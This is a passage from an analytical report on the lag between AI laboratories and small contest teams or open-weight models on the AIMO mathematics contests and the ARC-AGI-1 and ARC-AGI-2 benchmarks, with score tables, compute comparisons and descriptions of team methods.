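The length of the lag depends heavily on the starting date, as gpt-oss-120b shows. Given its AIMO 3 scores, an entry built on it could plausibly have solved 43 of the AIMO 2 problems as soon as its weights came out in August 2025, at least on AIMO 3 hardware. The lag would then be about five months counted from March 2025, or between seven and eight months counted from December 2024. Counted from September 2025, it would be minus one month, which would put the contest teams ahead of OpenAI.

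## What determines a winning score: the released model, the compute or the team?

In the 2026 AIMO contest, the released model mattered most, so much that a contestant who didn't train a model scored close to a company team. Earlier winners had to do far more of the work themselves.

Team Numina won AIMO 1 in 2024 by solving 29 of the 50 problems. According to PR Newswire's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* (2024), 1,161 teams took part and the winners received $131,072. The non-profit gathered 860,000 competition problems with solutions and used them to train a seven-billion-parameter model, according to *Our Partnership with Project Numina* by General Catalyst, one of its backers. NemoSkills won AIMO 2 in 2025 by solving 34 problems, against more than 2,200 teams, and received $262,144.

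*Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify* (Nakago, 2026) reports that AIMO 3 ended in 2026 without any entry reaching 47, the score needed for the largest prize. Nitarach lists 46 as the top score, but that is a leaderboard figure from April 2026, not a confirmed final result. The order of the teams changed considerably in the final ranking. Nakago's team, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, scored 43 on the public leaderboard and 41.5 on the private one, according to *SOTAのさらに先へ*, a talk by his teammate Yoshihara (2026). Half points were possible because AIMO 3 ran each submission twice and averaged the results. The winning private score was therefore at least 41.5 and below 47.

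Winning scores rose from 29 to 34 and then into the forties, but they aren't directly comparable because the problems became harder each time. AIMO 3 also replaced the four L4s with one much faster H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, while keeping the five-hour limit. The range of possible answers grew from 1,000 whole numbers to 100,000, so lucky guesses became rarer.

Running the same entry on two of the problem sets would show how much the conditions changed. Nitarach came close by entering a 14-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, the same size as the AIMO 2 winner, in AIMO 3. The model solved only three problems, but Nitarach attributes this to a mismatch in formats, so the score doesn't measure the model's mathematical ability.

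### How NemoSkills built its entry

NemoSkills started with Qwen2.5-14B-Base, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A base model has learned to continue text but has had little or no training in working through problems at length, so the team had to add that skill.

The team collected about 540,000 mathematics problems for distillation. The training set had 2.7 million solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and about half a million from QwQ-32B, another open-weight model. The team also taught its model to write short programs partway through a solution, run them, and use the results, which helps with long calculations and checking many cases.

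On Kaggle, NemoSkills, the AIMO 2 winner, had its compressed model work on up to twelve solutions to a problem in parallel and chose the answer by vote. The team used 64 votes and a trained method for picking the best solution only in its research, though Nitarach's comparison of the three contests attributes both to the winning entry.

No rule limited the training, which by a rough calculation used far more compute than the scoring run. If the DeepSeek-R1 solutions averaged 10,000 tokens, one pass through all 2.7 million would cover 27 billion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a 14-billion-parameter model would need about 2.3 × 10²¹ operations. One H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would take about 1,600 hours. The full total would be higher, because training usually involves several passes and DeepSeek-R1 had to write the solutions first.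 The scoring run had 20 chip-hours on slower L4s (four chips for five hours each).

The AIMO 2 result therefore came from both a heavy investment by the team and the decisions of DeepSeek and Alibaba to publish weights.

### Does the model outweigh everything else?

Nitarach's *Model Capability Dominates* examines this question using AIMO 3. The standard entry used gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, without further training. It made eight attempts at each problem, using code, and stopped when four agreed on an answer. If four never agreed, it took a vote that gave more weight to attempts in which the model was more certain. It had just under six minutes per problem on average.

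Nitarach then changed one thing at a time and submitted each version to Kaggle, which allowed one submission a day. Some changes were to the prompt, the model's instructions for approaching a problem. Nitarach tried separate prompts for beginning with small cases, working backwards and writing code first. Nitarach also mixed these prompts among the eight attempts, hoping that different approaches would lead to different mistakes and a more reliable vote. Other changes were to the number of attempts and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. The table gives the main results.

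| What changed | Scores out of 50 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Model, with eight attempts | gpt-oss-20b: 31.0; gpt-oss-120b: 39.3 | +8.3 |
| Model, with three attempts | gpt-oss-20b: 28.3; gpt-oss-120b: 36 | +7.7 |
| Attempts by gpt-oss-120b | Three: 36; eight: 39.3 | +3.3 |
| Attempts by gpt-oss-20b | Eight: 31.0; thirty-two: 26 | −5.0 |
| Code-first prompt, average of three runs | Standard: 39.3; code-first: 37.7 | −1.6 |
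| Other prompts and mixtures | Standard: 39.3; changed: 36 to 40 | −3.3 to +0.7 |
| Temperature | Standard: 39.3; changed: 37 to 40 | −2.3 to +0.7 |

The difference between the two gpt-oss models is the best evidence for the paper's title. Both come from OpenAI and ran in the same software, and the larger one solved about eight more problems whether they had three attempts or eight. More attempts didn't close the gap for the smaller model. When it had 32, each attempt had less time, and its score fell.

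The evidence on prompts is much weaker, because Nitarach tried most of them only once. The standard entry's scores ranged from 34 to 42, with a standard deviation of 1.7, so a single run of a changed entry would have to differ from the standard average by about 3.4 problems before luck became an unlikely explanation. A single run can mislead, as it did with the code-first prompt, which scored 41 on its first attempt, then 38 and 34. The experiments make it unlikely that any of these prompts adds five problems, but one of them could easily add one or two. Nitarach also claims that scores fall steadily as the prompts become more varied, but the two milder mixtures scored 40, slightly above the standard average.

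Nitarach reports 21 runs of the standard entry, but the submission log lists only 18. The three extra scores (40, 40 and 38) match those of the three mixed-prompt runs, so Nitarach may have counted those runs as standard by mistake. Leaving them out does not change the average.

A more serious mistake affects the explanation of why mixing prompts failed. If attempts tend to make the same errors, eight votes contain less information than eight independent ones. With a correlation of ρ between attempts, N votes are worth

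N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent votes. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth only 2.6. Nitarach estimated ρ separately for each problem and found a negative value in all 19 cases, concluding that the attempts already differed so much that varied prompts could not help.

The estimate cannot show this. If v of the N attempts are correct, Nitarach's formula is

ρ = [v(v − 1)/(N(N − 1)) − (v/N)²] / [(v/N)(1 − v/N)]

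This simplifies to −1/(N − 1), which depends only on the number of attempts and not on v. Eight attempts always give −0.143 and three always give −0.5, the values Nitarach reports. Putting −1/(N − 1) into the first formula makes the denominator zero, which would make eight votes count as infinitely many. The measured scores still stand, but the reason for them is still unknown.

The comparisons with other companies' models also need care. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Nemotron-Super-120B, from Alibaba and NVIDIA, both solved 23 problems. Nemotron-Super made only three attempts per problem, but gpt-oss-120b solved 36 with three attempts, so the number of attempts explains little of the difference. The software may explain more, because Nitarach had developed it around gpt-oss-120b, and the Qwen model crashed with its thinking mode on. A team that had spent months with the Qwen model would probably have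 solved more problems with it. Part of what Nitarach calls model capability is therefore how well the model and the software work together.

A comparison by AIMO's organisers gives the main claim some independent support. They tested gpt-oss-120b against Nemotron-Cascade-2-30B-A3B, whose developers report gold-medal performance at the 2025 IMO. They counted how many problems each model solved at least once in a given number of attempts, which removes the effect of voting. Nitarach reports that gpt-oss-120b solved more of both the public and the private problems at every number of attempts they tried, from one to 100.

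*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) mentions in a footnote that an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was among the three highest-ranked in AIMO 3. If a model that small finished near the top, the team's work must have counted for much more than Nitarach thinks. But this is hard to reconcile with gpt-oss-20b's average of 31. Štefánik and colleagues are also planning a separate track for models under ten billion parameters, so they may have meant the ranking among small models.

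### What can further training add?

Nitarach did not test further training, which was the main achievement of the AIMO 2 winners, but the Sakana AI team did. Yoshihara reports that the team trained gpt-oss-120b on 22,287 solutions to hard problems. Larger open-weight models had written the solutions, including Kimi-K2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, none of which would have fitted on the contest machine. The training ran on 32 GPUs and went through the solutions ten times, about 10 billion tokens in total.

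On the team's own set of 285 problems, accuracy by a vote of eight attempts rose only from 77.9% to 78.6%, or less than half a problem out of 50. After two passes and after five, the model was worse than at the start. A second method, reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, raised accuracy to 78.8%.

Nakago says the team found models of around 20 billion parameters easy to improve, but models above 100 billion "very" difficult with the datasets available to researchers. This helps reconcile the AIMO 2 and AIMO 3 results. NemoSkills began with a model that had not yet learned to reason at length, so it could gain a great deal by imitating DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI had already done that kind of training on gpt-oss-120b before releasing it. Contest teams can add less to a model when its developer has done more of the training before release.

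Teams could still have chosen better among the model's answers. The organisers estimated that gpt-oss-120b, given 20 attempts at each of the 50 private problems, found the right answer at least once on about 45.5 of them. Given 100 attempts, it did so on about 49. Nitarach's standard entry averaged about 39.5, though on the public problems. Voting rejected some correct answers the model had found, as it had for NemoSkills. Nakago calls problems where this happens "easy to guess, hard to verify".

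### Where the compute cap still matters

Better selection takes more compute, so the cap mattered. Yoshihara's team considered having the model compare several complete solutions and choose one, which they estimated could add eight percentage points, or four problems out of 50. They left this method out because its results varied too much. Another method, in which the model reads several of its own solutions and writes a better one, offered a possible gain of 16.9% but required keeping too much text in memory.

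The five-hour cap also determined which version of the model the team entered. The version trained by reinforcement learning had a best score of 44 on the public leaderboard, against 43 for the other, but it wrote longer solutions. To finish safely in time, it had to run at a lower temperature, where it performed worse, so the team submitted the other version. Even that version would not have finished within the limit without speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. This cut the running time on a set of 50 practice problems from 342 minutes to 253.

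Outside the contests, teams can use far more compute on each problem. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes an NVIDIA system that officially took part in the 2026 IMO and scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold medal cutoff. The run used about 4,800 processor-hours for six problems, or 800 per problem. An AIMO 3 entry has five processor-hours for 50 problems, or six minutes per problem, so the NVIDIA system used about 8,000 times as much on each one. IMO problems need more compute because they require full proofs. Much of the compute also turned out to be unnecessary, since the system had finished all four of its full-credit proofs within 76 minutes of the start of a session. Still, the example shows that a contest score is a poor guide to what an open-weight model can do with much more compute.

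### How one release set the starting point

In AIMO 3, many teams could start from the same model and much the same software. Nitarach started from another contestant's published notebook, which had scored 44 on the public leaderboard. Nakago calls it the best-scoring public notebook. Anyone could copy that notebook, add gpt-oss-120b, and expect to solve about 39 problems without training anything.

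gpt-oss-120b suited the contest unusually well. In Nitarach's setup, its weights took up about 75 of the H100's 80 gigabytes and left just enough room for eight attempts at once. A somewhat larger model would have needed heavier compression.

The model was also close to OpenAI's recent products, at least on easier problems. In a chart from OpenAI, it scored 97.9% with tools on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a qualifying contest for American high-school students. OpenAI's o3 model, released four months earlier, scored 98.4%. But such high scores can't show how far apart two models are on harder problems. The smaller gpt-oss-20b scored 98.7% on the same test, slightly more than the larger model, but solved eight fewer problems in AIMO 3.

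Contest scores therefore also depend on what companies decide to publish. If OpenAI had not released its two gpt-oss models, the best score among the models Nitarach tried would have been 23 instead of 39. The actual drop would have been smaller, because teams would have put more work into the other models. Still, a good part of the AIMO 3 result depended on OpenAI's decision, and without the release the diffusion lag would have looked longer even if the contestants had been just as skilled.

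The lag has two parts. The first runs from when a laboratory system reaches a score to when somebody releases weights capable of matching it. The second runs from that release to the first contest entry that matches the score. In AIMO 3, the second part was short, since the early leaderboard score of 38 came less than four months after OpenAI released the model.

The influence of gpt-oss-120b also reached beyond mathematics. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes a winning entry built on the official gpt-oss-120b template, although the entry ran Google's Gemma-4-31B. The entrant had added software that generated several possible moves and chose between them, but the best run had all of it turned off. This is one case in a different kind of contest, but it fits Nitarach's finding that elaborate additions to a good model often gain little.

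### How small are the small teams?

Several winning teams were small only in headcount. The seven NVIDIA employees behind NemoSkills worked almost around the clock, with colleagues in Armenia, Finland, Germany and Northern Ireland taking over when the Americans went to bed. NVIDIA reports that one of the seven, Ivan Sorokin, later came first in the ARC Prize 2025 with another NVIDIA employee, Jean-Francois Puget. Another, Igor Gitman, co-wrote NVIDIA's *One Model Family, Two Gold-Level Results* (2026), about the company's models for the IMO and its programming counterpart. People who win these contests may have colleagues, hardware and experience that an independent group would struggle to obtain.

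AIMO 3 is better evidence that small teams can keep up. Nitarach, who wrote *Model Capability Dominates* alone, spent nothing on training and reached 42 on the public leaderboard. Sakana AI's team, which had 32 processors, scored 43. Luck could easily explain the one-point difference. A strong released model can nearly erase the advantage of a well-equipped team, at least for problems of this type and under a tight compute cap.

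But neither contestant had to create the underlying ability. OpenAI paid to train gpt-oss-120b, and DeepSeek paid for the model that NemoSkills used to train its own. A small team would probably need much longer to build that ability alone.

Coding agents, AI systems that write and test software, make this distinction even less clear. While preparing an entry, a team could use a laboratory's best closed model to write the harness or find errors in the training code. The entry would contain only open weights, but part of its score would come from the closed model's help. As these agents improve, contest entries may catch up with the frontier faster even if open-weight models do not.

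Winning scores also overstate what a typical team can do, because they are the best of thousands. *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026), an announcement by Japan's National Institute of Informatics, reports more than 4,000 teams in AIMO 3. Suppose 4,000 teams had all submitted Nitarach's standard entry, and their scores followed a bell curve with an average of 39.3 and a standard deviation of 1.7. The best single run would probably score about 45. If each team's score were the average of two runs, the standard deviation would fall to 1.2, and the best score would be between 43 and 44. Chance alone would then put the winning score about four problems above the entry's true average.

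The prize rules also encourage risk-taking. Entries receive the problems one at a time in random order and must allot time to each before the next is revealed. According to Nakago, an aggressive plan gives a lower average score than a cautious one, but more widely scattered scores. Since only the top few places win money, the aggressive plan has a better chance of a prize. In Nakago's simulation, if 200 teams take that approach, about four reach 45, and a team with a better average has almost no chance of winning.

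If laboratories gain one problem a month on a set of 50, a winner who solves four extra problems by luck makes the diffusion lag look four months shorter than it is. AIMO's organisers could get a much more reliable score at little cost by running the winning notebook another ten or twenty times on the same hidden problems.

### The contest for fully open models

AIMO's June 2026 contest was a narrower test because it allowed only models from the OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus families. That ruled out gpt-oss-120b and the Qwen and DeepSeek models behind the leading entries in earlier contests. AIMO set six IMO-style problems, and experts graded the proofs.

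The results will show what people can achieve with models whose whole training is open to inspection. They can't extend the AIMO 1 to 3 series, because writing a proof is a different task from finding a whole number. With only six problems, one success or failure changes the score a lot. Fully open models may also trail for reasons unrelated to how fast capabilities spread, such as smaller budgets or stricter limits on the data their developers can publish.

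Outside that contest, *FM-Pochi-32B* gives an idea of how well such models perform. It describes further training OLMo 3.1 32B Think to write proofs and reports a score of 21 on the 2026 IMO, against 30 for NVIDIA's open-weight system. Training finished before the problems became public, so the model could not have memorised the answers. Nine points is a large gap at the IMO, where a complete solution earns seven. But the two systems probably had very different amounts of compute, so the gap can't be attributed to openness alone.

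## How far behind the laboratories were contest entries on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2?

On ARC-AGI-2, the best contest entry reached 24% about two weeks before any laboratory's own model did. The laboratories reached 85% first, probably by four to seven months.

The table gives the results behind both figures. Contest scores are for the private tasks and laboratory scores for the semi-private ones.

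| Date | System | Type | Test | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 Nov 2024 | ARChitects | Contest | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5% | — |
| 20 Dec 2024 | o3-preview, low compute | Laboratory | ARC-AGI-1 | 76% | $27, later $200 |
| 20 Dec 2024 | o3-preview, high compute | Laboratory | ARC-AGI-1 | 88% | Over $1,000 |
| Jun 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Laboratory | ARC-AGI-2 | 8.6% | $1.93 |
| Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | Laboratory | ARC-AGI-2 | 18.3% | — |
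| 3 Nov 2025 | NVARC | Contest | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Laboratory | ARC-AGI-2 | 31% | $0.81 |
| 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, preview | Laboratory | ARC-AGI-2 | 45.1% | — |
| 24 Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Laboratory | ARC-AGI-2 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Laboratory | ARC-AGI-2 | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| 12 Feb 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | Laboratory | ARC-AGI-2 | 84.6% | $13.62 |
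| 23 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Laboratory | ARC-AGI-2 | 85.0% | $1.87 |
| 9 Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Laboratory | ARC-AGI-2 | 89.2% | — |
| 9 Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Laboratory | ARC-AGI-2 | 92.5% | — |
| 17 Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 | Laboratory | ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8% | — |
| 4 Dec 2026 | Fields Model (Yi-Chia Chen) | Contest | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% | About $0.20 |

The 2024 and 2025 contest dates are the days submissions closed, and the 2026 date is the day the results came out. Most of the dates for laboratory scores from November 2025 to April 2026 come from There's An AI For That, a directory of AI tools. The laboratory scores from June 2026 onward come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which gives no costs for them. The contest cost per task assumes that the $50 allowance covers 240 tasks per run. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* divides the allowance by 120 instead, which gives 42 cents.

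### At 24%, the contest entry came first

No laboratory's own model had passed 24% by the time the 2025 contest closed on 3 November. When ARC Prize compared the main reasoning models in June, Claude Opus 4 scored highest, at 8.6%. Wizwand's benchmark listing, *Abstraction and Reasoning on ARC-AGI 2 (public evaluation)*, includes two stronger models from later that year, Grok 4 at 16% and GPT-5 Pro at 18.3%. Despite the listing's title, these are probably semi-private scores, because its figures for Claude Opus 4 and several other models exactly match ARC Prize's semi-private ones.

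The first laboratory models to pass 24% were Google's Gemini 3 Pro and a preview of Gemini 3 Deep Think. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) covers their ARC results on 18 November, and ARC Prize (2025) gives Gemini 3 Pro's ARC-AGI-2 score as 31%. The contest date was 15 days earlier than the laboratory date, so the lag is minus 15 days.

Fifteen days is the shortest lead the published dates allow, because NVARC, the winning team, may have had a 24% entry before the last day. The contest opened on 26 March, so the lead could formally be almost eight months, though one that long is hardly realistic. Google must also have had Gemini 3 Pro running internally before 18 November, so a Google model may have been able to score 24% before NVARC's could, and the published dates don't show which was first.

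NVARC's lead could also be due to luck. It scored 24.03% on 120 private tasks, with a standard error of almost four points. That was 5.7 points above GPT-5 Pro, but the standard error of the difference is about 5.3, so this comparison alone is weak evidence. The semi-private tasks give better evidence because GPT-5 Pro attempted them too. NVARC reported 27.64% on them, which put it 9.3 points ahead, or about 11 tasks. That lead is 1.7 standard errors if the two systems' failures were unrelated and 2.4 if they had a correlation of 0.5. Nguyen and Trinh later ran the team's released program three times without changes, and it scored between 28.5% and 29.9%. On this kind of puzzle, NVARC was probably ahead of every laboratory model then available.

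A stronger objection is that outsiders had already used their own software to raise laboratory models' scores above 24%. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists two such results, 26.0% by Eric Pang and 29.4% by Jeremy Berman, who used Grok 4. Berman's program has the model write plain-English instructions for solving a puzzle, tests them on the worked examples, and keeps improving the best ones. It scored nearly twice as high as Grok 4 alone. Both results date from September 2025, about a month and a half before the contest closed.

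Contest entries have harnesses too, so it seems fair to give the laboratories' models one. Contest entries would then have reached 24% about six weeks after the laboratories, instead of two weeks before them.

### The same thing had happened a year earlier

The 2024 contest used ARC-AGI-1, and the winning team, the ARChitects, scored 53.5%. According to ARC Prize's timeline, submissions closed on 11 November, and the foundation published OpenAI's o3 result on 20 December. Earlier laboratory models had scored far lower, so the contest reached 53.5% 39 days before a laboratory did by publication date, a lag of minus 39 days. OpenAI had presumably trained the model somewhat earlier, so the contest's true lead was shorter or may not have existed.

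In both years, contest entries lost their lead within weeks. On 3 November 2025, NVARC's entry was about six points ahead of the best laboratory model, and on 11 December the same entry was 30 points behind GPT-5.2 Pro. If the contest had closed at the end of December with the same winning score, contest entries would have lagged the laboratories by six weeks at the 24% mark.

In mid-December 2025, the laboratories could reasonably be described as 30 points ahead of small teams, with a laboratory spending about 79 times as much per task. The laboratories had opened nearly the whole gap in less than a month, so it did not represent a long delay.

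No later contest used ARC-AGI-1, so nobody can calculate a contest lag for o3-preview's 88%. Open-weight models give a rough substitute. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1 at two cents a task on 31 July 2026, just over 19 months after o3-preview. The open-weight lag could be shorter, since another open-weight model may have reached that score earlier. The price fell by a factor of more than 50,000, though o3-preview's cost was only an estimate. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had matched o3-preview's lower score for 49 cents a task, compared with $200.

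### At 85%, the laboratories were months ahead

In 2026, ARC Prize asked contestants to score 85% on the private tasks within Kaggle's limits, according to its *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* reports that four teams did so and shared a $150,000 bonus. One lucky run can't explain four teams reaching the goal.

The lag has no exact start or end date. Among the laboratories' models, GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% on 23 April, but Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had come within one task of that on 12 February, with 84.6%. (There's An AI For That lists Deep Think at 45.1% on the same date, but that was the November preview's score.) The first model clearly above 85% was Claude Fable 5, which scored 89.2% on 9 June.

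The contest date is 4 December at the latest. It is probably August at the earliest, at least for teams that used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the open-weight model behind one of the best-documented 2026 entries. NVIDIA was publishing instructions for running the model by late August, after Alibaba released the weights. The table shows the lag in months for each combination.

| Laboratory model taken as the first at 85% | Contest entry ready in late August | Contest entry ready on 4 December |
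|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (84.6%) | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| GPT-5.5 (85.0%) | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 (89.2%) | 2.6 | 5.9 |

The GPT-5.5 row gives the best estimate, four to seven and a half months. The upper end is probably too high. In 2024, almost four weeks passed between the close of submissions and the announcement of the winners. A similar delay in 2026 would lower the upper end to about six and a half months.

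Chen's entry, which scored 91.25%, was closer to the frontier than this suggests. GPT-5.6 was the first laboratory model to reach that level, on 9 July, so the entry lagged by at most five months. Chen's score has a standard error of 2.6 points. If the entry's true level was 2.6 points lower, Claude Fable 5 had matched it by June and the lag was up to six months. If it was 2.6 points higher, no laboratory matched it until GPT-6 in September, and the lag was about three months.

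These figures also assume that the private and semi-private tasks are equally hard. A two-point difference in difficulty would change the lag little at 24%, where laboratory scores were rising fast, but could change it by a month or two near 91%.

In 2026, GPT-6.2 leads Chen's entry by 4.6 points, whereas a year earlier GPT-5.2 Pro led NVARC by 30. The gap shrank partly because top scores are now close to the benchmark's ceiling. But the small teams also improved quickly, going from 24% to above 90% in about 13 months on the same four processors.

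### How NVARC reached 24%

NVIDIA employees built the winning entry, and the company promoted it as a four-billion-parameter model that beat far larger and more expensive ones. That was true when the contest closed, but Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 had both overtaken it by the time ARC Prize announced the winners.

The entry combined several models but relied mainly on a small language model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which the team had specialised for grids. Nguyen and Trinh, who spent much of 2026 trying to improve the released version, describe it in detail. The team cut the model's vocabulary to 16 tokens, including one for each of the ten colours and one for the end of a row, so it could write only grids.

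The team trained this model on 3.26 million samples from about 104,500 puzzles. A language model had written roughly 90% of the puzzles, along with the code that generated their grids, because people had written far too few ARC puzzles to train on.

On Kaggle, the program then handled each hidden puzzle in five steps:

1. It made 128 altered copies of the worked examples, by rotating and reflecting the grids and swapping colours, and trained a small add-on to the model's weights on them. This is the test-time training.
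2. It drew each test grid in 16 versions, also by rotating, reflecting and recolouring.
3. For each version, it searched for answers one cell at a time, and dropped any partial answer once its probability fell below 20%. Since probabilities can't add up to more than one, no more than a handful of complete answers could survive.
4. It turned the surviving answers back to the original orientation and colours, and had the model rate each one from eight new versions of the puzzle.
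5. It submitted the two answers that had turned up most often and had the best ratings.

Steps 2 to 4 are based on the idea that a correct answer should still look right when the whole puzzle is turned on its side, whereas a wrong answer often looks plausible from only one angle.

All this took 9 to 23 minutes per puzzle on one processor. The contest allowed four processors for twelve hours, an average of 12 minutes of processor time per puzzle, so the entry had little time to spare.

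Very little of NVARC's score can have come from a laboratory. DeepSeek R1, a far larger open-weight reasoning model, scored 1.3% on ARC-AGI-2 in ARC Prize's June 2025 comparison. NVARC started from a pretrained model and used another to write puzzles, but most of its score came from the synthetic data and the test-time training. ARC Prize notes that the ARChitects had won in 2024 with much the same method.

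### What changed in 2026

Nguyen and Trinh ran several models under the contest's limits and on the same 120 semi-private tasks, so their experiments help to separate the causes of the jump. Frieder submitted to the same leaderboard.

| System | Semi-private score |
|---|---|
| NVARC's released model, average of four runs | 28.96 |
| The same model after further work, average of five runs | 33.06 |
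| Qwen3.8-27B, early version | 26.81 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, final version | 44.03 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, Nguyen and Trinh | 56.67 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, Frieder | 87.22 |

The 2025 method seems to have been close to its limit. Nguyen and Trinh gained about four points by training NVARC's model further on 1,920 real ARC tasks and scheduling its work better. They also created 12,000 new rules and almost 96,000 puzzles, and checked that each rule behaved differently. No model trained on these puzzles did better than the one trained on real tasks alone. The synthetic puzzles may have been the wrong kind. For instance, their outputs were usually smaller than their inputs, while in real ARC-AGI-2 tasks the two grids are mostly the same size.

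The larger gains came from newer models that reason in words before they answer. Qwen3.8-27B first scored lower than NVARC's specialist because it kept running out of time. Nguyen and Trinh then set a firm limit on how long it could think. They gave every test grid one long attempt before any grid got a second, and had the model write a short program for each puzzle and check it on the worked examples. These changes and some further training raised the score by 17 points. They attribute most of the gain to how they ran the model rather than to the training.

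This is close to a direct test of how much the compute cap lowers scores. ARC Prize had tested the same model without a time limit, and it scored 42.4% at the highest effort setting, for 45 cents a task, and 22.8% at the lowest. A simple entry under the cap scored about 16 points below the highest-effort result, and careful engineering recovered the whole difference. The comparison is imperfect because ARC Prize ran the plain model, while the contest version also had extra training and a program checker, which might have raised the uncapped score too. Each figure also comes from only 120 tasks, so the standard error is about 4.5 points. But for this model, at least, the capped contest score was a fair guide to how the released model performed without the cap.

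### How Frieder's coding agents worked

Frieder's entry reached 87.22% on the public leaderboard with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the same model Nguyen and Trinh used to score 56.67%. It runs several independent agents on each puzzle. Each agent writes a program to turn the input grids into the output grids, instead of drawing the answer directly, then runs it and checks whether it reproduces the worked examples. If it doesn't, the agent can look at where the program went wrong and try again. Another agent, the refiner, then inspects the solutions and corrects the candidate answers.

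The worked examples make this possible because each agent can use them as a reliable test, without a human or a stronger model. A program can still fit every example and fail on the new grid, so the refiner remains useful.

The choice of model mattered because Qwen3.8-Flash-Next stores far more parameters than NVARC's four-billion-parameter model but doesn't need much more calculation per token. Each of its layers contains 512 small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, a design known as mixture of experts. The main part of the model has 125 billion parameters, and its tables for looking up short word sequences have another 51 billion, which is why Frieder gives its size as 176 billion. It uses only 6 billion parameters for any one token.

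Frieder removed some of the experts and compressed the rest because memory was limited. At three bits per weight, even the full 125 billion parameters would take about 47 gigabytes, roughly half of the contest machine's memory. The agents need the rest for their working text, and each agent running at the same time needs its own share. In Nguyen and Trinh's version, cutting each layer from 512 experts to 384 raised the room for working text from 0.55 million to 1.39 million tokens. Cutting to 296 experts, along with a few other savings, raised it to 1.96 million.

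Removing experts can also damage a model. Nguyen and Trinh found that the experts that matter for writing code differed substantially from those the model uses most often on ARC puzzles, and that keeping only the most frequently used experts lowered accuracy. Frieder repaired some of the damage by distillation. One of the two final submissions also used weights from reinforcement learning.

The 30-point difference between the two entries is the best evidence that a team's own work can still matter a great deal. On AIMO 3, by contrast, a contestant who did no training came within a point of a company team. Engineering probably helps more on ARC puzzles because an agent can test a program against the examples, whereas a contestant has no such check on the answer to a mathematics problem. In *No Silver Bullets*, Frieder doesn't attribute the result to any one component. Both scores are also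 the best of many submissions, but the luck this introduces could explain only a few points of the difference.

The agents in Frieder's entry ran on Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, which OpenAI publishes for anyone to use. Harness software like this can spread with almost no delay, even when the model it was built for stays closed.

In December 2025, ARC Prize called the remaining accuracy gap to 85% "primarily bottlenecked by engineering", but thought that efficiency would need new science and ideas. Within a year, four teams had reached 85% at about 20 cents a task. Whether Frieder's combination counts as a new idea is debatable, but most of its ingredients were already well known.

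### Open-weight models as their makers released them

The contest entries outscored the open-weight models that ARC Prize tested without any contest software. Among those models, Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines, scored 36.5% on 15 July 2026, and Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot AI, scored 60.4% a day later. Using Inkling alone to represent open-weight models would have understated their performance by about 24 points.

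The table compares four such models with the first laboratory model in the record above each score.

| Open-weight model | Date | Score | First laboratory model above it | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 15 Jul 2026 | 36.5% | Gemini 3 Deep Think preview, Nov 2025 | 7.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 Jul 2026 | 60.4% | Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | 17 Oct 2026 | 78.1% | Gemini 3 Deep Think, Feb 2026 | 8.1 |
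| Inkling 2 Small | 5 Nov 2026 | 81.7% | Gemini 3 Deep Think, Feb 2026 | 8.7 |

These models were five to nine months behind, and Chen's entry was at most five, even though it was confined to four modest processors and the open-weight models ran without that limit. The contest entries were closer to the frontier because their teams spent months on one type of puzzle, while the developers of the open-weight models had many other uses to consider. None of the four open-weight models had reached 85% by 20 November, so the contest entries reached that score first on this benchmark.

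The price of these models also shows that memory and time limit contest entries more than money does. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 61.4% in July at four cents a task, a fifth of what a contest entry may spend. DeepSeek can serve it at that price on data-centre hardware shared among many customers, whereas a contestant has to fit the whole model into 96 gigabytes and finish in one night.

The models' familiarity with ARC may have somewhat inflated all the 2026 scores. In 2025, ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think, given a grid of bare numbers, referred to them by their correct ARC colours, such as "green" and "magenta", though nobody had mentioned ARC or colours. Its training data evidently included plenty of ARC material. The foundation believes that this helps models solve the puzzles but can't tell how much. If laboratories trained on such material before open-weight developers did, the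 measured lag would partly reflect that difference in timing.

### Entries that inherit no large model

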